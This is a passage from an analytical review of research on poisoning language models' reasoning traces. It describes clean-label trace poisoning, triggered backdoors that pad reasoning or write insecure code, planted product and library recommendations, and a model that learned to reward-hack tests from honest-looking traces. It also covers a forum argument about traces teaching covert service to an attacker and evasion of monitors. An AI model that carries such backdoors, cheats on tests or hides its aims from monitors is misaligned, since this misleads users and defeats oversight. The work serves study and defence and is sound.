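| Model | AIME 2024 (30 questions) | GPQA Diamond (198) | MATH-500 (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 49.0% | 84.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 43.3% | 54.0% | 89.0% |
| 210 altered examples | 33.3% | 57.6% | 89.8% |
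| Range of all nine poisoned runs | 23.3–36.6% | 54.5–59.1% | 87.2–90.8% |

The two larger tests show no loss of accuracy from poisoning. All nine poisoned runs scored below the clean one on AIME, but a ten-point difference there is three questions, and there was only one comparable clean run. The run with 30 altered examples produced no diverted traces but still scored only 30.0%, so if the drop is real, the diversions don't seem to have caused it.

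### Did the model correct itself?

Foerster and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between traces and answers. One is that reasoning models detect when an argument has gone wrong and recover, and there is some direct evidence of this. At the highest dose, the model explicitly debated the mismatch between the two problems in 17 of 680 traces (the 680 include 280 questions with values of *x* from the training data). That 2.5% is far too small to account for a gap of about 50 percentage points. In one of these traces, the model went back and forth over whether the user had meant the Fibonacci problem or the factorial one, then solved the wrong one.

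Even if the count were higher, self-correction within the trace couldn't explain why most traces that ended on the wrong problem led to an answer about the right one. A trace that corrects itself ends on the right problem, so it isn't part of the 63.75%. The same is true of traces that mention the other problem and then drop it. Self-correction may explain why some traces stayed on course, but when a trace ended on the wrong problem and the answer was still about the right one, the correction happened after the trace had finished.

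### Or did the answer ignore the trace?

The other explanation is that the model learned to treat the two parts of its output separately. Many reasoning models write one special marker before the reasoning trace and another before the answer. Foerster and colleagues suggest that their model came to associate the first marker with diverted reasoning and the second with its normal reasoning.

The researchers observed the separation between the trace and the answer. In one published output, the trace goes through three wrong problems, and the answer then starts the original problem from scratch. They acknowledge that the role of the markers is conjecture. Their evidence is that some outputs contained extra markers by mistake, and the reasoning tended to change course at each one. An artificial marker designed to imitate the real ones also raised the share of diverted answers from 14% to 19.25%.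 The markers received two and a half to three times as much of the model's attention as an average token, but this was measured on ten outputs, and an ordinary line break also received about two and a half times the average.

In a simpler explanation, the markers play no special role. Every altered example paired a trace about one problem with a correct answer to another, so training rewarded the model for ignoring the trace. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and one of their variations supports it. When they also made the training answers wrong for the last problem in the chain, 84% of test answers to that problem followed the diversion. For the two earlier problems, whose training answers were still correct, the share stayed at about 14%.

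If this is right, clean-label poisoning has a drawback for the attacker. Keeping the correct answers makes the data look innocent, but it also trains the model to keep answering correctly. The drawback must be avoidable, though, since *Thought-Transfer* also kept its training answers clean and still affected the final response in over 80% of cases in some tests.

Foerster and colleagues suspect that the poisoning made the trace less influential, but they didn't measure its influence before the poisoning. Some of the separation between trace and answer probably existed already. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) edited the traces of six unpoisoned reasoning models. In one test, they inserted a false restatement of a multiple-choice question's options partway through the trace and let the model continue. A model passed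 if it caught the error and kept its conclusion, or followed the error and changed its conclusion to match. On hard science questions, the six models' average pass rates ranged from 46% to 58%. In the remaining cases, the conclusion didn't fit how the model had handled the error.

The wording of the false step mattered. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, passed 40% of the time when the step relabelled the options as part of ordinary forward reasoning, and 69% of the time when the same kind of error appeared as a second thought. Xiong and colleagues think models sometimes overlook forward steps and continue on a path they have already settled on.

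In another test, they rewrote the conclusion at the end of the trace. The models often reasoned further in the answer stage and departed from the rewritten conclusion. Three of the six models, including QwQ, derive from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the behaviour is at least relevant to Foerster and colleagues' experiment. Running the same test on Foerster and colleagues' clean and poisoned models would show how much the poisoning added to the separation between the written reasoning and the answer.

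The arithmetic problems may also have been too easy for the traces to have much influence. For example, 59! ends in 000 because it has many factors of 2 and 5, and a model can work this out in the first lines of its answer. A model has less room to start again on a problem that takes thousands of tokens to solve. Foerster and colleagues make the related point that fine-tuning does not easily override mathematical knowledge a model learned thoroughly in its original training.

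### Measuring whether a step matters

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what produced the answer. One way to measure it is to corrupt a single step and observe the answer, as Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) did in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took correct chains of reasoning, replaced one step with a fluent but false version, such as a multiplication with the wrong result, and cut off everything after it. Then they measured how much the model's preference for the right answer had weakened.

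Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a raw score. Let *m* be the score of the best correct answer minus the score of the best incorrect one. The measure is the percentage of this margin that the corruption removes:

faithfulness score = 100 × (*m*_clean − *m*_corrupted) / |*m*_clean|

If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the score is 75. A score of 0 means that the false step made no difference, and a score above 100 means that the model now prefers a wrong answer. The score can also be negative. If the margin rises from 8 to 10, the score is −25, because the model has become surer of the right answer after reading a false step. (Ye and colleagues also divide each margin by a constant for the model, to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of this ratio.)

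Three ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were tested on 100 examples per task. Every model scored at least 99% on school arithmetic and on simple logic puzzles.

| Model | Score on arithmetic | Score on logic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

In arithmetic, all three models relied heavily on the written steps. In logic, all three were nearly perfectly accurate, but one relied strongly on the steps, another relied on them weakly, and Gemma's result was worse than no reliance. Whether the trace matters therefore depends on both the model and the task, and it can't be inferred from accuracy. This suggests that an attack on traces should change far more answers in some settings than in others, but Ye and colleagues didn't test this prediction on poisoned models.

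They also report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, after which further steps have little or negative influence. Their detailed figures vary more widely. Influence peaked at step 5 or 6 of 8 in arithmetic, between steps 9 and 11 of 12 in a bracket-matching task, and between steps 11 and 16 of 16 in logic. For two of the three models, the peak in logic was the last step, so there were no later steps where influence could decline.

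Cutting off the rest of the chain also makes the scores harder to interpret. A high score might come partly from the missing steps as well as the false one, and a low score might only mean that earlier steps had already determined the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and suggest replacing the corrupted step without cutting the chain. The contrast between tasks is too large for these problems to explain, but they may affect the estimated location of the horizon.

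### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A model whose answers don't depend much on its reasoning traces could reason badly and still score well. This happens even without an attacker. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined grade-school mathematics problems in which every step can be checked. The share of correct answers that came with an invalid trace was 0.5% on problems that took 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Training for twice as long made no difference.

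Bad traces in the training data needn't lower scores either. Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch on traces that had nothing to do with the problem, each paired with a correct solution. These models did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *Position* (2025), which argues that people read too much into such traces, reports that fine-tuning on incorrect traces with correct answers worked better than fine-tuning on correct traces. These experiments used problems whose steps a program can verify, so the results may not carry over to open-ended argument. Still, a fine-tuned model's good score is very weak evidence about the traces it trained on.

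Imu and colleagues, whose grid of reasoning and answers appeared earlier, produced the combination deliberately. For each of three reasoning tasks, they fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,800 examples, half of them degraded. The models learned four combinations from the grid, one per stage. Stages 1 to 3 paired the right answer with correct, weak and incorrect reasoning, respectively, and stage 4 paired a wrong answer with incorrect reasoning. The table shows how often the models produced the intended combination, averaged over the three models, and their accuracy when no trigger was present.

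| Task | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Accuracy without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts (EntailmentBank) | 75.6% | 77.8% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Logic (PrOntoQA) | 95.2% | 93.3% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 95.6% | 93.3% | 92.2% | 91.4% |

In Stage 3, the important one here, individual models gave a right answer with wrong reasoning in 70% to 100% of cases. These models reasoned about the question they were asked but made false steps, whereas Foerster and colleagues' model wrote about one problem and answered another. In Stage 4, wrong training answers again led to wrong answers in use, which agrees with the 84% result above.

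A separate controller in the serving system tracks which triggers a user's requests have contained and passes the model a hidden signal for the current stage. The attack's name is therefore misleading, because it suggests a disease that spreads by itself. Without the hidden signals, stage 3 appeared in 20% to 27% of outputs on the science task, and stage 4 almost never appeared. On the logic task, stages 2 to 4 all fell to around 50%.

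Models also don't pass through stage 3 naturally on their way to stage 4. When the researchers left stage 3 out of the training data, the models produced it only 7% to 13% of the time at the point where it should have appeared. Fine-tuning taught four separate behaviours, and the controller selected between them.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The researchers graded the responses by hand and, judging by the percentages, probably graded about 30 per model and stage on two tasks and 70 on the third. They report accuracy without triggers but give no comparable score for the original models, so it is unclear how much the attack reduced normal performance. Some of the false reasoning is also crude. In one published stage 3 output, the last line states a conclusion that contradicts the line before it, which a person reading the trace would probably notice.

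### Longer reasoning with the same answer

An attacker can also make reasoning wasteful without making it false. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to pad their traces with text that contained no real steps when a trigger appeared. Across two mathematics benchmarks, triggered traces were on average between 7 and 64 times as long as normal ones. The attack counted as successful if a trace was more than twice the normal length, and in nearly every setting all the triggered traces were. Reducing the poisoned share of the training data from 30% to 10% didn't lower the success rate for the two models tested.

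The harm is mostly financial, because a customer who pays by the token would still get the right answer but pay much more for it. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues estimate that a triggered response took three to five minutes instead of five to ten seconds and used 26 times as much electricity.

Whether the answer stays right depends on the model. For the two largest, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, accuracy didn't change in six of eight comparisons and changed by less than 8 percentage points in the other two. For some smaller models it changed much more, by as much as 86 points on school arithmetic. That change was almost certainly a drop, although under the paper's formula the sign of the figure would mean a rise. A model can gain 86 points only if it starts below 15%, which is hard to believe of a reasoning model on easy problems. Liu and colleagues suspect that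 very long traces overload small models, and note that shorter padding is more stable.

Each result uses only 15 test questions per model and benchmark, so one question changes a score by almost 7 percentage points. The researchers also screened the questions and removed runs with unusual or degenerate traces. This could easily have removed failed attacks, so the 100% success rates are probably slightly too high. The increase in length is so large that neither problem casts much doubt on it. The claim that the attack preserves the answers is weaker, and it looks false for the smaller models.

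### Harmless reasoning with a harmful answer

One small, informal experiment tried the reverse, harmless reasoning followed by a harmful answer, in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. In a simple version, every time the trigger was present, the model reasoned helpfully about the question and then replied with a fixed hostile phrase.

In the more demanding version, the researcher fine-tuned the model to write insecure code when a trigger appeared and secure code otherwise, with innocent-looking reasoning in both cases. The attempt failed, and about 40% of the model's programs seemed insecure whether or not the trigger was present. The researcher tentatively suggests that the harmless reasoning steered the model towards secure code. This would fit Ye and colleagues' results on arithmetic, since a model may need its trace to work out a program but doesn't need it to repeat a fixed phrase.

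The evidence that the harmless reasoning kept the model from learning the backdoor is weak. The judge was another language model, which had wrongly flagged 29% of programs known to be secure. False alarms at that rate would shrink a real difference between the two conditions, but they wouldn't hide a strong backdoor unless the judge also missed most of the insecure programs, and nobody measured how many it missed. The training may also have failed for an unrelated reason. The researcher proposed training a second model on traces that openly plan the insecure code, for comparison. If that model learned the backdoor and the first one still didn't, the harmless reasoning would be the likely cause.

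## Can a distortion taught on one subject appear in another?

Foerster and colleagues tested their model on the same kinds of problem that the altered traces covered. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari and colleagues asked whether a model could learn a distortion from traces attached to questions on one subject and show it on another subject that no training question covered.

Researchers altered 10 of the 1,000 reasoning traces in the s1K dataset, all for organic chemistry problems, and left the questions and correct answers unchanged. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the modified dataset and asked it 100 questions from the target task.

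Two of their aims stayed within organic chemistry. They wanted the model to recommend a nonexistent textbook when asked for study materials, or to teach that aromaticity, an extra stability found in some ring-shaped molecules, occurs only in molecules like benzene. Two more aims concerned online privacy, which is unrelated to chemistry. They wanted the model to recommend one company's VPN, a service that encrypts a user's internet traffic and hides where it comes from, or to claim that a VPN makes people completely anonymous.

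| Aim | Related subject (chemistry) | Unrelated subject (privacy) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a product | 79% | 69% |
| Teach a false concept | 43% | 22% |

The original model did none of these things in any answer. The chemistry figures are averages over three training runs, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The privacy figures come with no measure of spread.

In a programming experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues altered 200 of 20,000 traces, none of them about web scraping (writing programs that collect data from web pages). The model's scraping programs then loaded an unverified library in place of a well-known one 98% of the time. In one published trace, the model produces the genuine library's name and then rejects it, giving the reason that the false one is newer. The researchers think this attack worked so well because code is predictable and the altered traces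 covered many programming tasks. But this experiment used 20 times as many altered traces as the chemistry experiments, so the result doesn't show that code is an easier target.

### How far did the distortion travel?

The training questions were unrelated to privacy, but the altered traces did mention it. When asked about privacy, the model repeated remarks about VPNs that had appeared in the traces for chemistry problems, rather than developing a mistaken view of VPNs from distorted chemistry. This makes the result easier to explain, but anyone who checks a dataset by the topics of its questions would still miss those remarks.

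The effect of distance between subjects is also less clear than it looks in the table. With 100 questions, a rate near 70% is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the fall from 79% to 69% could be chance. The fall from 43% to 22% is too big to be chance, but the two experiments planted different errors, and the one about aromaticity may have been easier to teach. Planting the same claim about VPNs through traces on computer security, then through traces on chemistry, would separate the effect of distance from the effect of the error chosen.

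In the chemistry experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues also asked 100 questions on other topics, such as physics and mathematics, and the planted behaviour never appeared. This is good evidence that the model wasn't recommending the book to everyone, but weaker evidence that the distortion was confined to chemistry, because few questions about physics or mathematics call for a chemistry textbook. Chaudhari and colleagues give no such figure for the privacy or programming experiments.

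Testing a model on many tasks can reveal spread that tests on a few topics would miss. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes 108 models that were each poisoned to produce planted content on one task, then tested on 140 others. When the poisoned task was dialogue, the median rate of planted content on the other tasks was 0.3%. When it was writing verse, 16 of 36 models produced the planted content more than 60% of the time on at least one other task. One of those models produced it more than 10% of the time on 106 of the 140 tasks.

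### Why is a recommendation easier to plant than an error?

Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that a planted error has to compete with correct information from the model's original training. A fictional textbook has no such competition, because that training included no text saying the book is bad or doesn't exist. The model can also add the title to an otherwise helpful answer without contradicting anything.

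The way they are scored probably widens the gap. A recommendation counts if it appears once in an answer, while an error counts only if the model never corrects it. Suppose an answer has five natural places to mention a product, and the model uses each with a probability of 27%. At least one mention then appears in 79% of answers (1 − 0.73⁵). Now suppose an explanation has five steps at which the model could recall the correct rule, and it fails to do so at each with a probability of 85%. The error then remains in only 44% of answers (0.85⁵). These probabilities are invented to resemble the chemistry results, but they show that a strong influence on each step can still produce a modest success rate.

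Raising the limit on the model's reasoning length partly tests this idea. The recommendation rate stayed at around 80% however long the trace was. The success rate for the false concept fell by 12% as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which Chaudhari and colleagues interpret as self-correction, but the error returned from 4,096 tokens onward. If longer reasoning only gave the model more chances to recall the right rule, the rate should have kept falling. Perhaps once a model has accepted the error, its further reasoning supports the error.

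The aromaticity examples also show how an answer key can miss such an error. In the usual textbook rule, a flat ring with a continuous circuit of shared electrons is aromatic if the number of those electrons is 2, 6, 10 and so on. The cyclopentadienyl anion, a ring of five carbon atoms with six such electrons, is therefore aromatic. The poisoned model classified it as non-aromatic on the grounds that it doesn't resemble benzene. The model correctly classified cyclooctatetraene, which has eight such electrons, as non-aromatic, but partly for the same bad reason. An answer key would mark that answer correct, but a student who learned the reasoning behind it would misclassify molecules such as the cyclopentadienyl anion.

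### Model size and further training

Larger models learned both the useful reasoning and the distortion better. Compared with the original models, training on the poisoned dataset lowered benchmark scores at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but raised them at 7 and 14 billion, where the attack also worked more often. Benchmark scores and the attack's success rate also rose together during training, with the attack levelling off after three or four passes through the data. A developer who stopped training early to avoid the distortion would therefore lose much of the benefit.

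Chaudhari and colleagues then tried two kinds of further training on models that already had the planted behaviour. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model for three more passes over new clean traces, either alone or mixed with the original poisoned dataset. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse. All 10,000 pairs were about mathematics.

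| Model | Further training | Attack success | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | None | 81% | 50.5% | 86.0% |
| 14 billion | Clean traces only | 80% | 48.5% | 85.8% |
| 14 billion | Clean traces plus original data | 83% | 52.0% | 86.6% |
| 3 billion | None | 60% | 32.0% | 63.8% |
| 3 billion | Preference training, one pass | 56% | 31.3% | 61.8% |
| 3 billion | Preference training, two passes | 51% | 30.3% | 51.2% |

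The clean traces made no real difference, since a difference of one percentage point is only one question in a hundred. The researchers think the model had learned the behaviour as a concept rather than as a superficial habit. A simpler explanation is that ordinary reasoning problems rarely raise the target subject, so the clean data didn't teach the model to answer differently when it came up.

Preference training lowered the attack's success rate by 9 points, but it also lowered the model's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test by almost 13. Chaudhari and colleagues suspect that the preference data conflicted with the reasoning the model had learned, so training removed good habits along with bad ones. It is odd that training on mathematics damaged mathematical ability this much, and a better-tuned run might have given a different result. The researchers only had enough computing power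 to try this on the small model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether preference training could repair a larger one.

### Do poisoned models really get better?

Chaudhari and colleagues say that their attack improves benchmark scores by 10% to 15%, which gives people a reason to adopt the poisoned dataset. The scores did rise compared with those of the model before any reasoning training. But the poisoned dataset still contained 990 clean traces, and people train on s1K because clean traces raise scores.

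A fair test would compare the poisoned model with one trained in the same way on the clean version of the dataset. The privacy results don't include such a model, but another team, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on clean data in *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They used s1K-1.1, a version of the dataset with traces written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and their result is in the last row of the table.

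| Training of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | 78.0% | 39.4% | 20.0% |
| Poisoned, VPN recommendation | 88.2% | 51.0% | 33.3% |
| Poisoned, false claim about VPNs | 88.2% | 45.5% | 33.3% |
| Clean s1K-1.1 | 88.2% | 51.0% | 30.0% |

The clean model and the model that recommended a VPN scored the same on two tests and differed by one question out of 30 on AIME. The exact matches are partly luck, because Yu and colleagues used their own training settings and took the median of five evaluations. It is still hard to see any sign that the poison helped. The model trained to make the false claim gained only 6 points on GPQA, below the advertised range.

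Other work on clean traces also finds large gains. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), training on clean mathematics traces raised the scores of Qwen2.5-14B-Base, which has no instruction training, from 65.7% to 87.2% on MATH-500 and from 8.0% to 33.7% on AIME. *s1* (2025), the paper that introduced s1K, reports that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 50.0% on AIME after clean training. Foerster and colleagues measured 26.7% before fine-tuning.

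Chaudhari and colleagues found that varying the poisoned share of the data had only a marginal effect on benchmark scores. This supports the claim that poisoning does little harm to scores, but not that it improves them, so a user would have no reason to prefer the poisoned dataset to a clean copy. Someone who only compared the model before and after training would be pleased with either dataset.

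Ten traces with an extra remark about VPNs are a very mild disturbance, and scores can stay high after much cruder damage. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), researchers corrupted 70% of the digits in their training traces, producing statements such as "1+1=3", and average accuracy was still 62%, about 4 points lower than after training on correct traces. Accuracy fell to 2.7% only when they corrupted every digit.

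### Why did these answers change?

Training on ten altered traces changed most answers in some of these experiments, while training on 210 changed only a small minority in Foerster and colleagues' main experiment. Both attacks kept the training answers correct. Neither team ran an experiment to explain the difference, so the explanations below are inferences from how the two studies worked.

The most likely explanation is that the training answers counteracted one attack but not the other. Foerster and colleagues' training answers rewarded the model for ignoring the trace on the same kinds of problem they later tested. The correct answers in *Thought-Transfer* were solutions to chemistry problems. No training example showed the model how to answer a privacy question without recommending a VPN, so the correct answers did not counteract the attack on those questions.

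*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* provides some support for the part about disregarding traces. In one experiment, small models were trained on mathematics problems paired with the right answer and a trace from an unrelated problem. They then answered 82% of problems in the training range correctly but never produced a valid trace. They solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 20% of those with fifteen. On problems of 23 operations, beyond the training range, they scored 17%, barely better than the 15% that always answering zero would have scored, while a model trained on valid traces scored 58%. A model can evidently learn to answer without a relevant trace when the problem has a short route to the answer, as many of Foerster and colleagues' arithmetic problems did.

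The attacks also trained models to do different things. A model can recommend a VPN and still answer the user's question well, but diverting the answer means abandoning the question. The false concepts fall in between, since they contradict part of what the model has learned but keep the answer on the subject, and their success rates of 22% and 43% are also in between. Differences in model size and training method could matter too, although the effect of the larger model's greater mathematical ability would be hard to separate from the effect of the choice of task.

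A fairly small experiment could test the main explanation. Researchers could add a few dozen ordinary privacy questions, with answers that recommend no product, to one copy of the poisoned dataset, and the same number of questions on another subject to a second copy. If only the privacy questions made the attack fail, then the attack probably worked because the original dataset lacked opposing examples.

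It is also unclear how much the recommendation in an answer depends on the trace. In the published outputs, the VPN company appears in both the trace and the answer, which is consistent with the trace leading to the recommendation. But the model could instead have learned to associate the company with privacy, and so mention it in both places. Removing the company from the trace and having the model continue from there would help distinguish these explanations.

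### Do traces generalise better than answers?

An argument on an AI safety forum gives a broader reason to worry about altered traces. Suppose an attacker wants a model to secretly serve somebody's interests in situations the attacker can't predict. Training on questions and answers teaches the model what to do in the situations shown, so the attacker may need a large and varied collection. A trace can also show how to notice that those interests are at stake and choose an action that would help. If the model learns to think this way, a few traces might be as effective as many answers. Supervised fine-tuning suits this purpose because it can teach reasoning the model would never have written by itself, while reinforcement learning needs the model to produce some of that reasoning first.

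The author concedes that such traces would be easy to spot, because explicit statements about serving somebody's interests would appear in both the training data and the model's later reasoning. A monitor could flag them unless an attacker had compromised it too. The author also leaves open whether the model would learn a strategy or just imitate the wording. The most useful of the proposed tests checks whether the model holds back in a situation that resembles its training examples but where acting would hurt the interests it is supposed to serve.

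*Thought-Transfer* gives this argument only modest support. Chaudhari and colleagues needed just ten altered traces to get a product recommendation into most of the model's answers to unfamiliar questions, but recommending one product takes no planning and little judgement. They also didn't compare altered traces with the same number of altered answers, so their results can't show which generalises better. Spread between tasks doesn't settle that question, because the planted content in *Localize-and-Detect* spread too.

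The LessWrong post *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* gives better evidence that traces matter when every answer is clean. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each included one incorrect test. The model could cheat by writing a special case just to pass that test. The researchers collected solutions under an instruction that encouraged cheating, discarded those that cheated, and trained the model on 146 honest ones with the instruction removed. The model then cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind.

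Part of this might be subliminal learning, as with the German number lists, so the researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before, cheated less. All of them cheated more than they did when trained with the encouraging instruction left in. The visible reasoning about tests therefore seems to have had some effect apart from subliminal learning.

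A commenter suggested that models have firmer habits about their answers than about their reasoning. Training of this kind would then mostly change how they reason, and their answers would follow because they tend to keep the two consistent. This would help explain why traces can outweigh honest answers, but nobody tested it by training a model on the honest programs without their traces, a control that the post's author agrees would be valuable. If that model cheated just as much, the reasoning couldn't be the cause.

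The traces in this dataset were also less blatant than assumed in the forum argument. Half of them mentioned the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. But of ten random traces the author checked, two seemed clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. The altered traces in *Thought-Transfer* didn't contain an openly stated bad aim either, and an automated reviewer missed most of them unless it also rejected many clean ones.

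## Can careless reasoning habits learned from harmless problems weaken safety?

The altered chemistry traces in *Thought-Transfer* mentioned the VPN company that the model later recommended. By contrast, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned models on school mathematics with correct answers and no harmful content. Most of the models then complied with harmful requests more often than before. In the clearest experiment, this increase seems to have come from the kind of reasoning in the traces.

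Yan and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, call the effect reasoning-induced misalignment. They gave each model 300 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a standard safety test, and GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 1 to 5. The misalignment rate is the share of responses that scored 3 or more, so one percentage point equals three responses. This is a narrow sense of "misalignment", because a model can have a high rate without being hostile or deceptive in ordinary conversation.

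### Three ways to avoid effort

To find bad habits, the researchers had a language model read the traces of Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, and flag anything suspicious. The traces came from both mathematics problems and harmful requests. The researchers grouped the results into three "effort-minimizing" patterns:

- *Confirmatory reasoning* looks for reasons to support a first answer instead of re-examining it.
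- *Reliance on heuristics* uses a shortcut or a familiar option in place of analysis.
- *Deviation from instructions* settles for doing part of what the user asked.

Grading only against an answer key would miss some careless habits. For example, a model asked for the expected sum of two dice might guess the correct answer, 7, and look only for reasons to agree. It might also pick 7 because that is the usual answer to questions about two dice, or give 7 without the working the user wanted.

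The categories are loose. One published problem was to work out how far someone cycled in two stretches with a rest between them. Qwen3-4B considered whether the rest affected the distance, correctly decided it didn't, and got the right answer. The reviewing model flagged this reasoning as fabrication or rationalisation with 85% confidence, though it looks more like checking an assumption than avoiding effort.

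### Same answers, different habits

Yan and colleagues started with long, machine-written traces for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They used GPT-4o-mini to edit the traces into two versions, one with careless patterns added and one with them removed. Both versions kept the original final answers and were similar in length.

The researchers fine-tuned eight models on each version. Four were dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and four were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. The table shows the change in each misalignment rate in percentage points.

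| Model | Type | Patterns removed | Patterns added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | −5.69 | +22.17 | 27.86 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | Dense | −6.77 | +21.27 | 28.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Dense | +0.30 | +7.66 | 7.36 |
| OLMo2-1B | Dense | +1.00 | +0.29 | −0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture | −2.07 | +21.07 | 23.14 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | Mixture | −0.65 | +5.73 | 6.38 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mixture | +29.20 | +36.00 | 6.80 |
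| OLMoE-7x1B | Mixture | −0.72 | +4.63 | 5.35 |

With the patterns added, the rate rose by an average of 12.85 points in the dense models and 16.77 in the mixture-of-experts models. With the patterns removed, it fell by 2.94 points in the dense models and rose by 6.44 in the others. (These published averages differ from the averages of the rows by up to 0.15 points.)

The averages conceal large differences between models. Mixtral rose by 29 points even on the cleaned traces, and without it the mixture-of-experts control group would have fallen slightly. The last column better isolates the effect of the patterns, which added 23 to 28 points in three models, 5 to 7 in four, and nothing in OLMo2-1B. By this measure, the dense models were affected more than the mixture-of-experts models, by an average of about 16 points compared with 10, whereas the raw averages rank the two groups the other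 way. OLMo2-1B may be too small to carry the habit over to other subjects, but OLMoE, which also uses about 1 billion parameters at a time, showed a small effect.

The two versions had the same problems and final answers, so those can't explain the gap. Yan and colleagues also repeated the training on subsets that differed in sentence structure, formal connectives, long words or length. The gap was between 21 and 29 points every time, although they describe it as 30 to 40, which doesn't match their figures. They don't compare either version with the unedited traces, so their results don't show how much harm ordinary machine-written reasoning does.

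The careless version mixed several habits, so this experiment can't show which one mattered most. Some evidence comes from a test without any training, in which the researchers steered the eight models towards or away from each habit as they answered. In 19 of 24 comparisons, the misalignment rate was higher when the model was steered towards the habit. The average gap was 12 points for confirmatory reasoning, 9 for heuristics and 8 for deviation from instructions.

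This work uses training data with correct answers, unlike most research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad material leads to broadly harmful behaviour. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), for example, training on mildly wrong mathematics made 4% of a model's answers misaligned, while training on the most wrong mathematics did so for over 60% of its answers to unrelated questions. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because a reasoning trace that invents reasons for a guess is already slightly dishonest.

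### Is it the reasoning or the mathematics?

GSM8K also comes with ordinary, shorter solutions, and training on those raised the misalignment rate by about 5 points on average. To test whether the reasoning was responsible, Yan and colleagues kept the story in each problem but replaced the question with one that a model could answer by copying from the story. For example, in a problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends, they replaced the question of how many she sold altogether with the question of what she sold.

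On average, training on the copying questions changed the rate by −0.05 points, compared with +5.27 for the originals. The average is near zero because the rate fell in six models, by up to 5.3 points, but rose by 7.2 in Mistral-7B and 13.3 in Mixtral. In those two related models, training without any reasoning produced most of the harm. All eight models had a higher rate after the original questions than after the copying ones, by 3 to 11 points, which is better evidence that reasoning plays a role. This comparison is still imperfect, because a copied answer is one short sentence and gives a model less text to learn from.

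Yan and colleagues also suggest that training on harder problems weakens safety more. The rate rose by 0.94 points after training on 401 arithmetic sums, 0.96 after 500 mixed problems and 4.96 after GSM8K. But GSM8K has over 7,400 problems. Counting repeated passes, training used about 22,000 worked examples from GSM8K and at most 3,500 from either of the other sets, so the amount of training could explain the trend equally well.

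A follow-up that shares an author with the original found the effect in some models but not others. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on at least 10,000 unedited, harmless reasoning traces and then gave them the HEx-PHI requests.

| Model | Harmful responses before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.3% |
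| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (two runs) | 7.0% | 6.3% and 4.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 34.0% | 30.7% |

The rate roughly doubled in the two smaller Qwen models and fell in the other three. Gemma and Ministral also lost mathematical ability, so they are a poor test of whether better reasoning reduces safety. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model is a better counterexample, because its science scores rose in both runs and it didn't become less safe. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model on a different mathematics dataset, its rate rose only to 12.7%, and its reasoning scores fell.

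Training with no special connection to reasoning can do far more damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning all of a model's weights on just 100 harmless general instructions produced an attack success rate above 52% on HEx-PHI, even when the examples were chosen to conflict least with safety training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a possible reason. The first training updates hardly affect the directions that refusals depend on, but the curvature of the loss bends later updates towards them.

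General drift of this kind could account for Mixtral's 29 points. It is a less natural explanation for the 28-point gap between two versions of the same traces, but it could still contribute. If careless solutions are less familiar to a model than tidy ones, training on them might have changed the weights more, and that larger change, rather than the careless habit, might have weakened refusals. Comparing models whose weights had changed by the same amount would help settle this.

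### How could a reasoning habit affect refusals?

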